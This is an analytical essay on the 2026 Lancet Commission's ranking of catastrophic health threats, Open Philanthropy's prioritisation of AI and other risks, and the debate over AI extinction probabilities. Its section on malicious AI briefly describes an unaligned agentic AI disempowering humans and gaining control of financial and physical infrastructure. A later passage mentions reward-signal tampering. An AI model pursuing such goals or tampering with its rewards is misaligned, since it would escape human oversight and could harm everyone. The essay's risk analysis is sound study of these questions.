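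The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The report lists 17 catastrophic threats for the years 2025 to 2100, including obesity, smoking, income inequality, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, but not asteroids or supervolcanoes. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chaired the commission with Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

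IHME (2022) introduced the commission in December of that year with an open-ended list of threats: pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance. AI was not on the list, but the commission identified malicious AI as a threat early in its work. In an October 2026 episode of IHME's podcast *Global Health Insights*, Murray recalled that three years earlier policymakers "just laughed at us" for taking it seriously.

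### How hundreds of threats became seventeen

The commissioners started with hundreds of possible threats, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026). Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) gives three criteria for choosing among them: how much harm to health the commissioners expected, whether they had data to model it, and whether practical policies could prevent or reduce it. The third criterion resembles the rule Pamlin and Armstrong used in 2015 to exclude gamma-ray bursts.

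The commission arranged the results as a pyramid, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes from the top down:

1. threats that could cause human extinction by 2100;
2. major catastrophic threats, each forecast to cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100;
3. the wider range of risks and causes that affect health.

The top level has two entries, malicious AI and a nuclear conflict large enough to cause a worldwide famine. The second level has fifteen: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that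 a billion DALYs is roughly the health burden of two COVID-19 pandemics. It is only 0.4% of the 246 billion DALYs the commission expects from all disease and injury by 2100.

Accounts differ on which loss must exceed a billion healthy years for a threat to qualify. Kanem, quoted from the launch in Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), said it was the total loss in the commission's reference scenario, its baseline forecast. Dockrill says it was the avoidable loss. A disease that caused the loss of three billion healthy years whatever governments did would therefore qualify under Kanem's version of the rule but not under Dockrill's.

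The commission calls the avoidable part the "amenable burden", defined as the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst future. Murray explained that the team looked at how countries had fared over about 35 years, then asked what would happen if the whole world followed the best or the worst of them. Obesity, for instance, has risen only a little in some countries and sharply in others.

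This method is a sensible way to avoid both utopian and apocalyptic scenarios, but it cannot produce a worst case for nuclear war, an AI catastrophe or a supereruption, because no country has suffered any of these in the past 35 years. The commission had to judge the rarest and most severe dangers in some other way.

### Why asteroids and supervolcanoes are missing

The commission accepted that asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions could in theory cause human extinction. Anderson and Dockrill report that the commission left these events out because they were too unlikely to happen before 2100. Murray said in *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast from the Washington research organisation CSIS, "We excluded meteors." The commission also excluded mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, because nobody has made any and it was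 too early to quantify the danger.

To reach the top level, a threat therefore had to be both capable of causing extinction and likely enough, though neither Anderson nor Dockrill gives a minimum probability. If the commission had applied the superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament to every danger, the cut-off would have fallen between 0.074%, their median for extinction from nuclear weapons, and 0.0043%, their median for extinction from natural causes other than disease.

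The two natural hazards could still have entered at the second level, where the test is a billion DALYs. A rough calculation shows how close they come. Suppose that each death costs 50 healthy years and that the world has 10 billion people. The chance that an impactor 3 km across arrives in 75 years is about 0.00075%. Even if it killed everyone, the expected loss would be

0.0000075 × 10 billion × 50 ≈ 4 million DALYs

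which is less than a two-hundredth of what the rule requires. Leaving out asteroids was clearly right by this standard.

Supereruptions come much closer to the threshold. With a return period of 15,000 years, the chance of one by 2100 is 0.5%. Weighted by that chance, an eruption that killed a billion people would contribute 250 million DALYs, a quarter of the threshold, and one that killed four billion would reach it. At the highest eruption rate that Rougier and colleagues considered consistent with the record, 1.4 billion deaths would be enough. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, so it would probably fall short of the threshold, but perhaps by less than a factor of ten.

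The avoidable loss would be smaller than the total, since governments can't stop an eruption and could only reduce the deaths that follow, mainly by protecting the food supply. Much of that work would be the same for a nuclear famine, which also begins with particles in the upper atmosphere that block sunlight. A country that acted on the nuclear entry would therefore be better prepared for a volcanic winter, even though the list does not include one.

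### What counts as malicious AI

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the commission's report on how AI could cause a catastrophe. People could use it to design biological weapons, to operate nuclear weapons autonomously, or to attack hospitals and banks around the world with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. The last route to catastrophe is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". Such a system might adopt intermediate goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate humans, and would be most dangerous if it gained access to financial networks, infrastructure or physical tools.

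The entry's name does not fit the last pathway, in which a system escapes its developers' control. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus is using it maliciously, but an uncontrolled system may harm people without anyone intending it. The distinction matters for policy because vetting customers and restricting access to dangerous information would help against terrorists but not against a system that its developers cannot control. Infobae describes the entry as covering deliberate uses of AI, and a reader who relied on the name would probably think the same.

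The nuclear entry overlaps with the AI entry because its possible triggers include AI launching the weapons, as well as crises between nuclear powers, accidents and terrorism. The commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, but it had no similar record for AI.

### The estimate of 10.4 billion healthy years

According to Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* (2026), action to reduce the risk from malicious AI could avert about 10.4 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100. The table lists this estimate with other avoidable burdens from the commission's report.

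| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, billion DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Collapse of health aid | up to 1.5 |

CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* (2026) describes the AI figure as about the same as those for natural pandemics and obesity, but Dockrill and Anderson report an obesity figure more than twice as large.

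Murray told the podcast that the commission could not build a statistical model for AI and instead examined probabilities from specialists, ordinary citizens and superforecasters. CNN quotes the report as finding "wide divergence" among forecasters. Anderson traces the report's extinction figures, 0.4% from superforecasters (0.38% before rounding) and 3% from AI specialists, to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

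Neither CNN nor Correio do Estado explains how the commission derived 10.4 billion DALYs from such probabilities. But an expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so the figure's implications can be worked out. On the same assumptions as before, the death of 10 billion people would amount to 500 billion DALYs.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Whose forecast | Expected loss, billion DALYs |
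|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.9 |
| 2.1% | Implied by the commission's figure | 10.4 |
| 3% | AI specialists, 2022 | 15 |

AI's burden in DALYs would be about the same as climate change's using the superforecasters' number, and close to that of low educational attainment using the specialists' number. The assumed 50 years per death scales both results equally, so it does not affect the factor of eight between them, but it does affect the implied probability of 2.1%. The commission's nuclear figures, 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths, work out at 70 healthy years lost per death, presumably because they include illness among survivors or many deaths of children. At 70 years per death, the implied probability for AI falls to 1.5%.

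The table is too simple in two respects. It leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone, and counting them would raise the expected loss for a given chance of extinction. The commission's figure also covers only avoidable loss. If good policy could remove half the risk, the total expected loss would be about 21 billion DALYs, which on these assumptions requires an extinction probability of 4.2%, higher than the specialists' median.

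The best and worst futures are also harder to choose for AI than for obesity, where the gap between them comes from what countries have actually achieved. Treating the specialists' 3% as the worst future for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% as the best would give a gap of about 13 billion DALYs, but that figure would measure how much the two groups disagreed in 2022, not how much any policy could reduce the risk.

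The participants' forecasts were also four years old by the time the commission finished, and they predated the release of ChatGPT. Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* (2022) reported that the commission originally planned to publish its recommendations in 2024. Anderson contrasts the forecasts with a September 2026 statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. In the calculation above, 10% would mean 50 billion DALYs, more than twice the figure for obesity. His estimate is a poor replacement for a survey, because he is one person and has chosen to work on the problem, but it shows how far a new survey might move the result.

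### What healthy life-years can and cannot compare

The commission measures threats by the years of healthy life they take away, so it can compare a steady harm such as smoking with a sudden one such as nuclear war. The British government could not fit the two kinds together in its National Risk Register and had to move the slow harms out. The commission's unit also includes depression and back pain, which a count of deaths would miss, and it gives more weight to the death of a child than to that of a very old person.

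However, an expected loss doesn't show how the harm is spread across possible futures. Obesity will certainly cost billions of healthy years, though how many is uncertain. If the chance of extinction from AI is 2.1%, the loss from extinction is zero in about 98 futures out of 100, and in the other two it is around 500 billion DALYs, twice what the commission expects from all disease and injury by 2100. A health minister who wants to be sure of saving lives would therefore work on obesity first, while one who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would start with AI.

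DALYs also count only the losses of people who exist. In an extinction, they would include the healthy years lost by everyone then alive, but not the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later. The US assessment mentioned an estimate that 80 trillion people could still be born. If 10 billion people died in an extinction, the calculation would leave out 8,000 future lives for every death it counted.

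The education figure shows the same feature of the unit in a milder form. Dockrill reports that schooling reduces the projected burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, so part of the benefit comes from people never being born. Few would object to this when women choose smaller families, but it means the unit cannot measure what is lost when a generation is never born.

It also does not measure freedom or control over one's own life. If an AI system took permanent control of the world and kept everyone in excellent health, Ord would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would cause no DALYs.

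The pyramid makes up for some of this. By DALYs alone, malicious AI and nuclear war would rank below obesity and low educational attainment. They are at the top because the commission gave extinction its own level, based on a judgement about the importance of human survival that DALYs cannot measure.

Murray gave climate change as one reason for looking as far ahead as 2100, and said that the largest effects of today's emissions come in the next century. The calculation therefore stops just before those effects begin, which helps explain why limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C saves only 1.89 billion DALYs.

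### Recommendations, caveats and reactions

The commission mainly recommends that governments pay for health systems that are ready for these threats, invest much more in new technology such as vaccines, and set up a permanent monitor that updates the assessment regularly. Murray wants the commission's findings to go to finance ministers and heads of state as well as health ministers. He also wants every government to have a group with its own budget whose job is to anticipate threats.

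Better hospitals and faster vaccines would help if someone used AI to design a virus, but they would do little about an AI system that had escaped human control. The monitor is more useful here because an annual review could add mirror life or replace the 2022 forecasts without waiting for another commission.

The commission warns against treating its numbers as a ranking of priorities or as predictions. Governments may change course in response to them, and Murray said this was why the team gave a range of futures. The commission also warns against adding the burdens together, since one person's lost years may be due to obesity, high blood pressure and poverty at once. CNN adds that the AI estimates are theoretical because no malicious AI event "of a truly global magnitude" has happened.

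Vlădescu (2026), an early critic, accuses the commission of joining the prophets of the apocalypse and straying outside its expertise into AI, climate and finance in the Romanian newspaper article *Cele mai grave amenințări la adresa omenirii, stabilite de Comisia Lancet*, but does not dispute any particular estimate. The charge is partly fair on AI, because the commission's strength is in modelling disease and it had to take its probabilities of extinction from others. It is less fair on climate change, whose health effects such researchers normally study.

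Enthusiasts have overstated the report as well. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) calls it the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century from current data. But the Oxford conference had already asked for such a probability in 2008, and the project that supplied the commission's figures for AI had asked for one in 2022.

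Some public health researchers want their field to take on more of these dangers than the commission did. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, a peer-reviewed article, treats supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI as a single class of problems and argues that public health has largely neglected them. Preparing for a global food supply failure, for example, would fit within public health whether the cause was a war or a volcano.

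## How Open Philanthropy chose among catastrophic risks

Unlike the Lancet commission, a foundation with a limited budget has to rank dangers by priority. Open Philanthropy, a US funder that mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, compared about a dozen catastrophic risks between 2013 and 2015 and published its reasoning as it went. It began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its older reviews now appear under the new name.

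### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the post announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) defines the three criteria it uses to compare causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and it matters because a dollar usually achieves more where others give little. Tractability is how much more progress philanthropic money could bring. The earlier posts mostly use the term "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness.

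The three criteria are proxies for cost-effectiveness. Importance can be defined as the benefit of solving 1% of a problem, tractability as the percentage of the problem solved when funding rises by 1%, and neglectedness as the percentage by which one more dollar raises funding. Their product is the benefit of one more dollar. An extra $1 million raises the budget of a $20 million field by 5%, but that of a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. The product of importance and tractability would therefore have to be 50 times higher in the larger field for the money to do as much good there.

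Open Philanthropy did not calculate such products for catastrophic risks. It relied on short reviews, conversations with specialists and informal ratings.

Alexander Berger, then an analyst at GiveWell and now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, applied the criteria to these risks as a class in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). He thought they did well on importance and neglectedness. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to future generations, who cannot hold today's governments to account, and the rest is spread so widely that no group has much reason to lobby for it. He thought the risks did worse on tractability, because a funder would struggle to know whether it had made a very rare event less likely. Berger tentatively judged that the strengths outweighed this weakness.

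### The reviews of asteroids and large eruptions

Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) cites a US National Research Council estimate that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year. In most years no one would die, and the average comes largely from rare, enormous disasters. Another estimate had put the average for giant impacts alone at perhaps 3,000 a year. By September 2011, however, astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and none of the 911 threatened Earth in the next few centuries.

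Berger worked out how much risk remained. An impact large enough for a possible global catastrophe happens about once in 700,000 years, and astronomers had not yet found 7% of the asteroids that could cause one. The remaining risk over a century was therefore

(100 ÷ 700,000) × 0.07 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. Comets might add a similar amount. He considered asteroids more tractable than most catastrophic risks but also more crowded, because NASA and the B612 Foundation, a private group, were already working on them.

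The B612 Foundation hoped to raise $450 million for a space telescope that would find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across. According to Physics Today's *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015), NASA ended its support for the project after the foundation missed technical deadlines and failed to raise enough money.

Coefficient Giving's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013) concluded that, for a given level of harm, eruptions were a much larger risk than asteroids. It also found no major organisation explicitly trying to reduce the humanitarian risk. Volcanoes therefore did better than asteroids on importance and neglectedness, but badly on tractability, because nobody could prevent an eruption or reliably predict its size.

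In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2013), the volcanologist Stephen Sparks suggested preparing for a very large eruption by modelling its aftermath, looking for volcanoes capable of one, and improving methods for imaging the magma beneath them. He thought eruptions somewhat smaller than the largest deserved particular attention because they happen every few hundred years and would still disrupt the whole world. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, probably caused crops to fail as far away as New England the following summer.

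GiveWell's *A conversation with Sean Brocklebank on April 18, 2013* (2013) discusses a global system for detecting eruptions early. Brocklebank, an economist, thought that a few years' warning of a massive eruption might be possible, and that countries could use the time to build food reserves, partly by feeding fewer crops to livestock.

### Why biosecurity and AI became priorities

By March 2015, Open Philanthropy had rated each danger informally. The table shows seven of its ratings, with 1 as the highest priority.

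| Danger | Level of risk | Opportunities for a philanthropist | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | 1 |
| AI | High | Highly uncertain | 2 |
| Geoengineering | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | 2 |
| Solar storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | Medium-high | Few remaining | 3 |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Low | Few remaining | 4 |
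| Near-Earth asteroids | Low | Moderate | 5 |

Biosecurity covers natural pandemics, biological weapons and laboratory accidents. Open Philanthropy (2015) considered it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI. It also liked that some measures would help against both natural diseases now and engineered ones later. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight, and Open Philanthropy was partly concerned that one country might try it alone. It ranked nuclear weapons lower largely because other philanthropists were already giving the field tens of millions of dollars a year.

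The foundation judged crowdedness differently for different dangers. Berger noted that the US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, roughly 250 times the yearly spending on asteroid detection, yet he called asteroids the more crowded cause. He gave more weight to philanthropic money than to government money, partly because a foundation might influence how a government spends a much larger sum. But that argument applies to asteroids too, and the 2013 review had suggested lobbying governments for a telescope. The more convincing reason to prefer biosecurity was that a pandemic was far more likely than a large impact.

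In June 2014 Berger ranked AI third among his leading candidates, after biosecurity and geoengineering, and expected to spend less on it than on either. Most AI researchers did not regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. He remained interested because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified this lack of concern. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, added in a note that he found AI considerably more promising, because the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it had little chance of making a difference.

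In early 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI risk. After the conference, an open letter called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update".

That August, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that if the researchers who signed the letter meant to support work on loss of control, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had not thought about the danger, it argued, their inattention was also a reason to err on the side of concern. The second argument is weaker. Inattention among experts means that nobody has examined the danger properly, which is a good reason to fund an examination but not evidence that the danger is large.

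The Future of Life Institute received more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 so the institute could fund more of them, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy then made AI a higher priority.

In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority that year. He gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. His main doubt had been whether the problem was tractable, because work on the systems of 2016 might not help with the very different systems of the future. He became less worried about this because transformative AI might arrive soon enough for current methods to matter, and because researchers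 had described concrete problems to work on, such as how to keep a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal.

Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident with AI was very likely. His case depended on the size of the possible harm, the shortage of funders and the chance that early work would be useful. He also warned that it would be easy to do harm, for example by encouraging sensational press coverage that led to premature or counterproductive regulation.

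### A worked comparison

The following example, which uses invented inputs, shows how a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can rank above a small one that spending reliably reduces. Either catastrophe would kill everyone, and each programme costs $100 million.

| | Large, poorly understood risk | Small, well-understood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 2% | 0.001% |
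| Chance that the programme works | 5% | 100% |
| Share of the risk it removes if it works | 2% | 50% |
| Expected reduction in risk | 0.002% | 0.0005% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. A dollar spent on the large risk does four times as much good, even though that programme fails 19 times out of 20.

The 5% chance of success is the assumption most likely to reverse this ranking. The two options are equal at 1.25%. If the true chance is 1%, the expected reduction falls to 0.0004% and the small risk becomes the better choice. A funder would find it very hard to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, because most such programmes fail either way and the catastrophe they are meant to prevent may never come.

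The size of the large risk matters just as much. With the other inputs unchanged, it has to be at least 0.5% for the first programme to come out ahead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for AI was 0.38%, which is below this threshold, while the AI experts' was 3%, well above it.

The table also assumes that a failed programme does no harm. If the programme had a 4% chance of backfiring and increasing the risk by as much as success would have reduced it, the net benefit would be the same as with a 1% chance of success. The small risk would then rank higher again. The possibility of doing harm, which Karnofsky warned about, can therefore change the ranking. A telescope that looks for asteroids is much less likely to backfire.

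### The case for spending on natural hazards

Jason Matheny argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that asteroid defence is cost-effective when future lives count. A hypothetical $10 billion programme that halved the one-in-a-million risk of extinction Ord gives for asteroids and comets this century would save an expected 4,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $2.5 million each. If the 3 quadrillion future people estimated in the 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report are counted, it would save an expected 1.5 billion lives, at less than $7 each.

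This is a strong reason to prefer asteroid defence to many ordinary public projects, if future people count equally and humanity would otherwise last for millions of years. But counting future lives increases the value of preventing extinction from AI by the same factor, so it is not a reason to rank asteroids above AI.

Asteroid detection may also be worthwhile for the people alive today. If the private telescope had cost $450 million, prevented 90% of the 91 expected deaths a year for 50 years, and allowed someone to deflect every dangerous asteroid it found, it would have saved about 4,100 lives at roughly $110,000 each, not counting the cost of any deflection. At the $1.6 billion that NASA now expects to pay for NEO Surveyor, a telescope with a similar aim, the cost would be about $390,000 a life. Both figures are far below the $28 million a life that Posner used.

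NASA has made progress since the 2013 review. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that astronomers had found about 45% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. Congress had wanted 90% by 2020. NEO Surveyor, which NASA plans to launch by June 2028, should find many of the rest because it will detect the heat of asteroids that reflect little visible light. Surveys have already found most of the kilometre-sized asteroids, so the remaining work mainly protects cities and countries.

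In 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. The test makes those surveys more useful, because a warning helps more if someone can act on it. But collision is the only deflection method NASA has tested, and Dimorphos is only about 160 metres across.

Cassidy and Mani (2022) argue in *Huge volcanic eruptions* that large eruptions are far more likely than comparable impacts yet receive far less money. The US government's assessment supports the first claim. Its return period for a supereruption is 15,000 years, which makes one about 670 times as likely as an impact by an object 3 km across. If each supereruption killed 100 million people, near the bottom of the assessment's tentative range, the average would be about 6,700 deaths a year, more than 70 times the National Research Council's figure for asteroids. Berger's earlier guess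 that all natural catastrophes together cause an expected hundreds or thousands of deaths a year now looks low.

Even when the expected toll is high, spending is justified only if it reduces that toll. If $10 million a year on monitoring and food planning prevented 1% of the expected deaths, it would save about 67 lives a year at $150,000 each. That is similar to the private telescope's cost per life, but the 1% is a guess.

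Open Philanthropy used a broad definition of catastrophe, which favours such work. Coefficient Giving says in another post that its programme includes disasters that could kill a significant fraction of humanity without directly threatening extinction.

### Current spending

The next table compares what funders spend on the three dangers. The figures cover different things, and the one for volcanoes is old.

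| Field | Amount | Date | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary defence | $41 million | Fiscal year 2025 | NASA's programme for observing near-Earth objects |
| Planetary defence | $1.6 billion in total | Launch due by June 2028 | NEO Surveyor |
| Volcanoes | About $1 million in total | 2013 estimate | Global Volcano Model, a project to improve data on past eruptions |
| AI safety | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants |
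| AI safety | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | The same areas at Coefficient Giving |

Spreading NASA's cost for NEO Surveyor over ten years would add $160 million a year and bring the planetary defence figure to about $200 million, most of it for one telescope. The inspector general found that only one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office in May 2025, so even a fairly well-funded field can lack staff.

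Spending on very large eruptions is harder to establish. The 2013 review described it as relatively small and mostly for basic research. Many countries monitor their volcanoes for ordinary eruptions, which also helps with large ones, so the $1 million project is an example of what the work costs, not the field's total spending.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is almost four times NASA's yearly budget for observing near-Earth objects. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million during 2026.

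Other donors have also increased their giving. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a rough list of the main funders, add up to about $500 million for 2025 if Coefficient Giving's own figure replaces the bulletin's higher estimate. The total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leave out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own systems.

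Neglectedness is no longer as clear a reason to favour AI as it was in 2015. That year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Musk's $10 million was to last three years. Together these came to roughly $5 million a year, about a quarter of the figure the 2013 review reported for asteroid detection. Philanthropists now give AI safety more than ten times NASA's observing budget. The argument for giving more now depends on AI being a much larger risk and on good projects still needing money.

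Coefficient Giving says that there are still good projects to fund and that its main constraint is staff time. It wants grantees to be more ambitious, and it has shortened its reviews so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. If powerful AI is only a few years away, money that arrives late may be worth much less. But faster reviews also leave less time to notice a project that would achieve little or do harm, and the worked example shows how important it is to catch such projects.

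### AI risk and present harms

Critics object that money spent on a speculative AI catastrophe could have gone to people who are suffering now. According to Coefficient Giving's own figures, lead poisoning causes about a million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it before the foundation and its partners set up a $125 million fund in 2024. The foundation committed nearly three times the value of that fund to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

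One reply to this objection is that the foundation's total giving is not fixed. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), the foundation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. AI safety accounted for roughly a third of that. The foundation is also increasing its giving to global health in 2026. The growth in AI spending has therefore not required cuts to health. But each dollar can still go to only one cause, and the objection is about where it would do more good.

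The other reply is that a small chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh a harm that is certain, even counting only people alive today. Whether the risk from AI does so depends on the forecast. With eight billion people at risk, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than lead poisoning causes, while the AI experts' median implies about three million.

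Expected deaths also don't measure how much of each harm the money would prevent. After Bangladeshi authorities acted against lead-contaminated turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. AI safety has no comparable measure of success, so a donor who wants evidence that a grant has worked has good reason to fund work on lead exposure instead. Karnofsky answered that philanthropy is well suited to supporting a field for years before anyone can tell whether it will succeed.

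## Whether a probability for AI can be compared with one for a natural hazard

Ord's table, the persuasion tournament and the Lancet commission all put AI on the same numerical scale as older dangers. Critics object that the figures for asteroids and eruptions come from repeated events under stable conditions, while those for AI come from judgement about something that has never happened. Human decisions will also change the risk from AI, so forecasters have no fixed quantity to estimate. On this view, a table with "1 in 10" for AI and "1 in 1,000,000" for asteroids misleads readers by making the two figures look comparable. Willis and colleagues had similar reasons for not focusing on probabilities in their assessment for the US government.

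### How far the natural figures rest on records

Past events show how often asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, explain the method for asteroids in an essay that gives the strongest version of the objection (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroids a special case because the method works only for a purely physical system.

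Human extinction, however, also depends on how people cope with the aftermath. An extinction probability for a volcano is therefore the measured frequency of eruptions multiplied by a guess at how likely an eruption is to cause extinction. Ord judged a supereruption at least nine times as likely to end humanity's prospects as Pamlin and Armstrong had in 2015. That gap is slightly larger than the factor of eight between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI.

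Eruptions may be no more frequent than they were 70,000 years ago, but people now depend on power grids and on harvests from other continents. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, write that the risks from eruptions and impacts have grown as societies have become more complex. Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, finds flaws in the argument that humanity's long survival shows natural risks to be insignificant, and thinks these risks may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. The survival record puts an upper bound on the chance that a natural hazard will kill everyone, but it provides little evidence about whether industrial civilisation would survive one.

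Modern societies also have food stores, medicine and asteroid surveys that their ancestors lacked, so greater complexity does not necessarily mean greater risk. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum's paper, lists near-Earth objects among the dangers that could be large but adds that researchers still need to establish how large.

### What the AI figures rest on

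Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. People have suggested comparing extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates, and the computing-power estimates do not address loss of control. The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

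Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good track record would not be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement here. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, her habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens her score only slightly each time. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, the two would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of having the better score. Under the Brier score, another common rule, they would need around a trillion, whereas the persuasion tournament has 38 resolved questions.

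This is a strong argument against treating success in forecasting elections or oil prices as a reason to trust someone's figure for the risk of extinction from AI, but it does not establish that such figures are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these forecasts. They do not discuss possible reasons for underestimates, because they think people who want restrictions on AI have to justify those restrictions.

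Human choices also make the comparison difficult. A reader's comment below the essay points out that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody acts, then ask how much a deflection would help. AI has no such baseline because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by stating their policy assumptions. Ord gave one total for a world that mostly ignored the dangers and another for the response he expected.

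### Why decisions still need a number

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people must work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

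A refusal to give a number can also hide one. Suppose a restriction on AI would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and officials regard its costs as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above

100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion) = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Officials who reject it as too costly are acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if they never write the figure down.

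Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this calculation. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject limits on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. But as another reader commented, that is also a judgement about an uncertain risk. Their better argument, about legitimacy, is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must justify the probabilities behind them.

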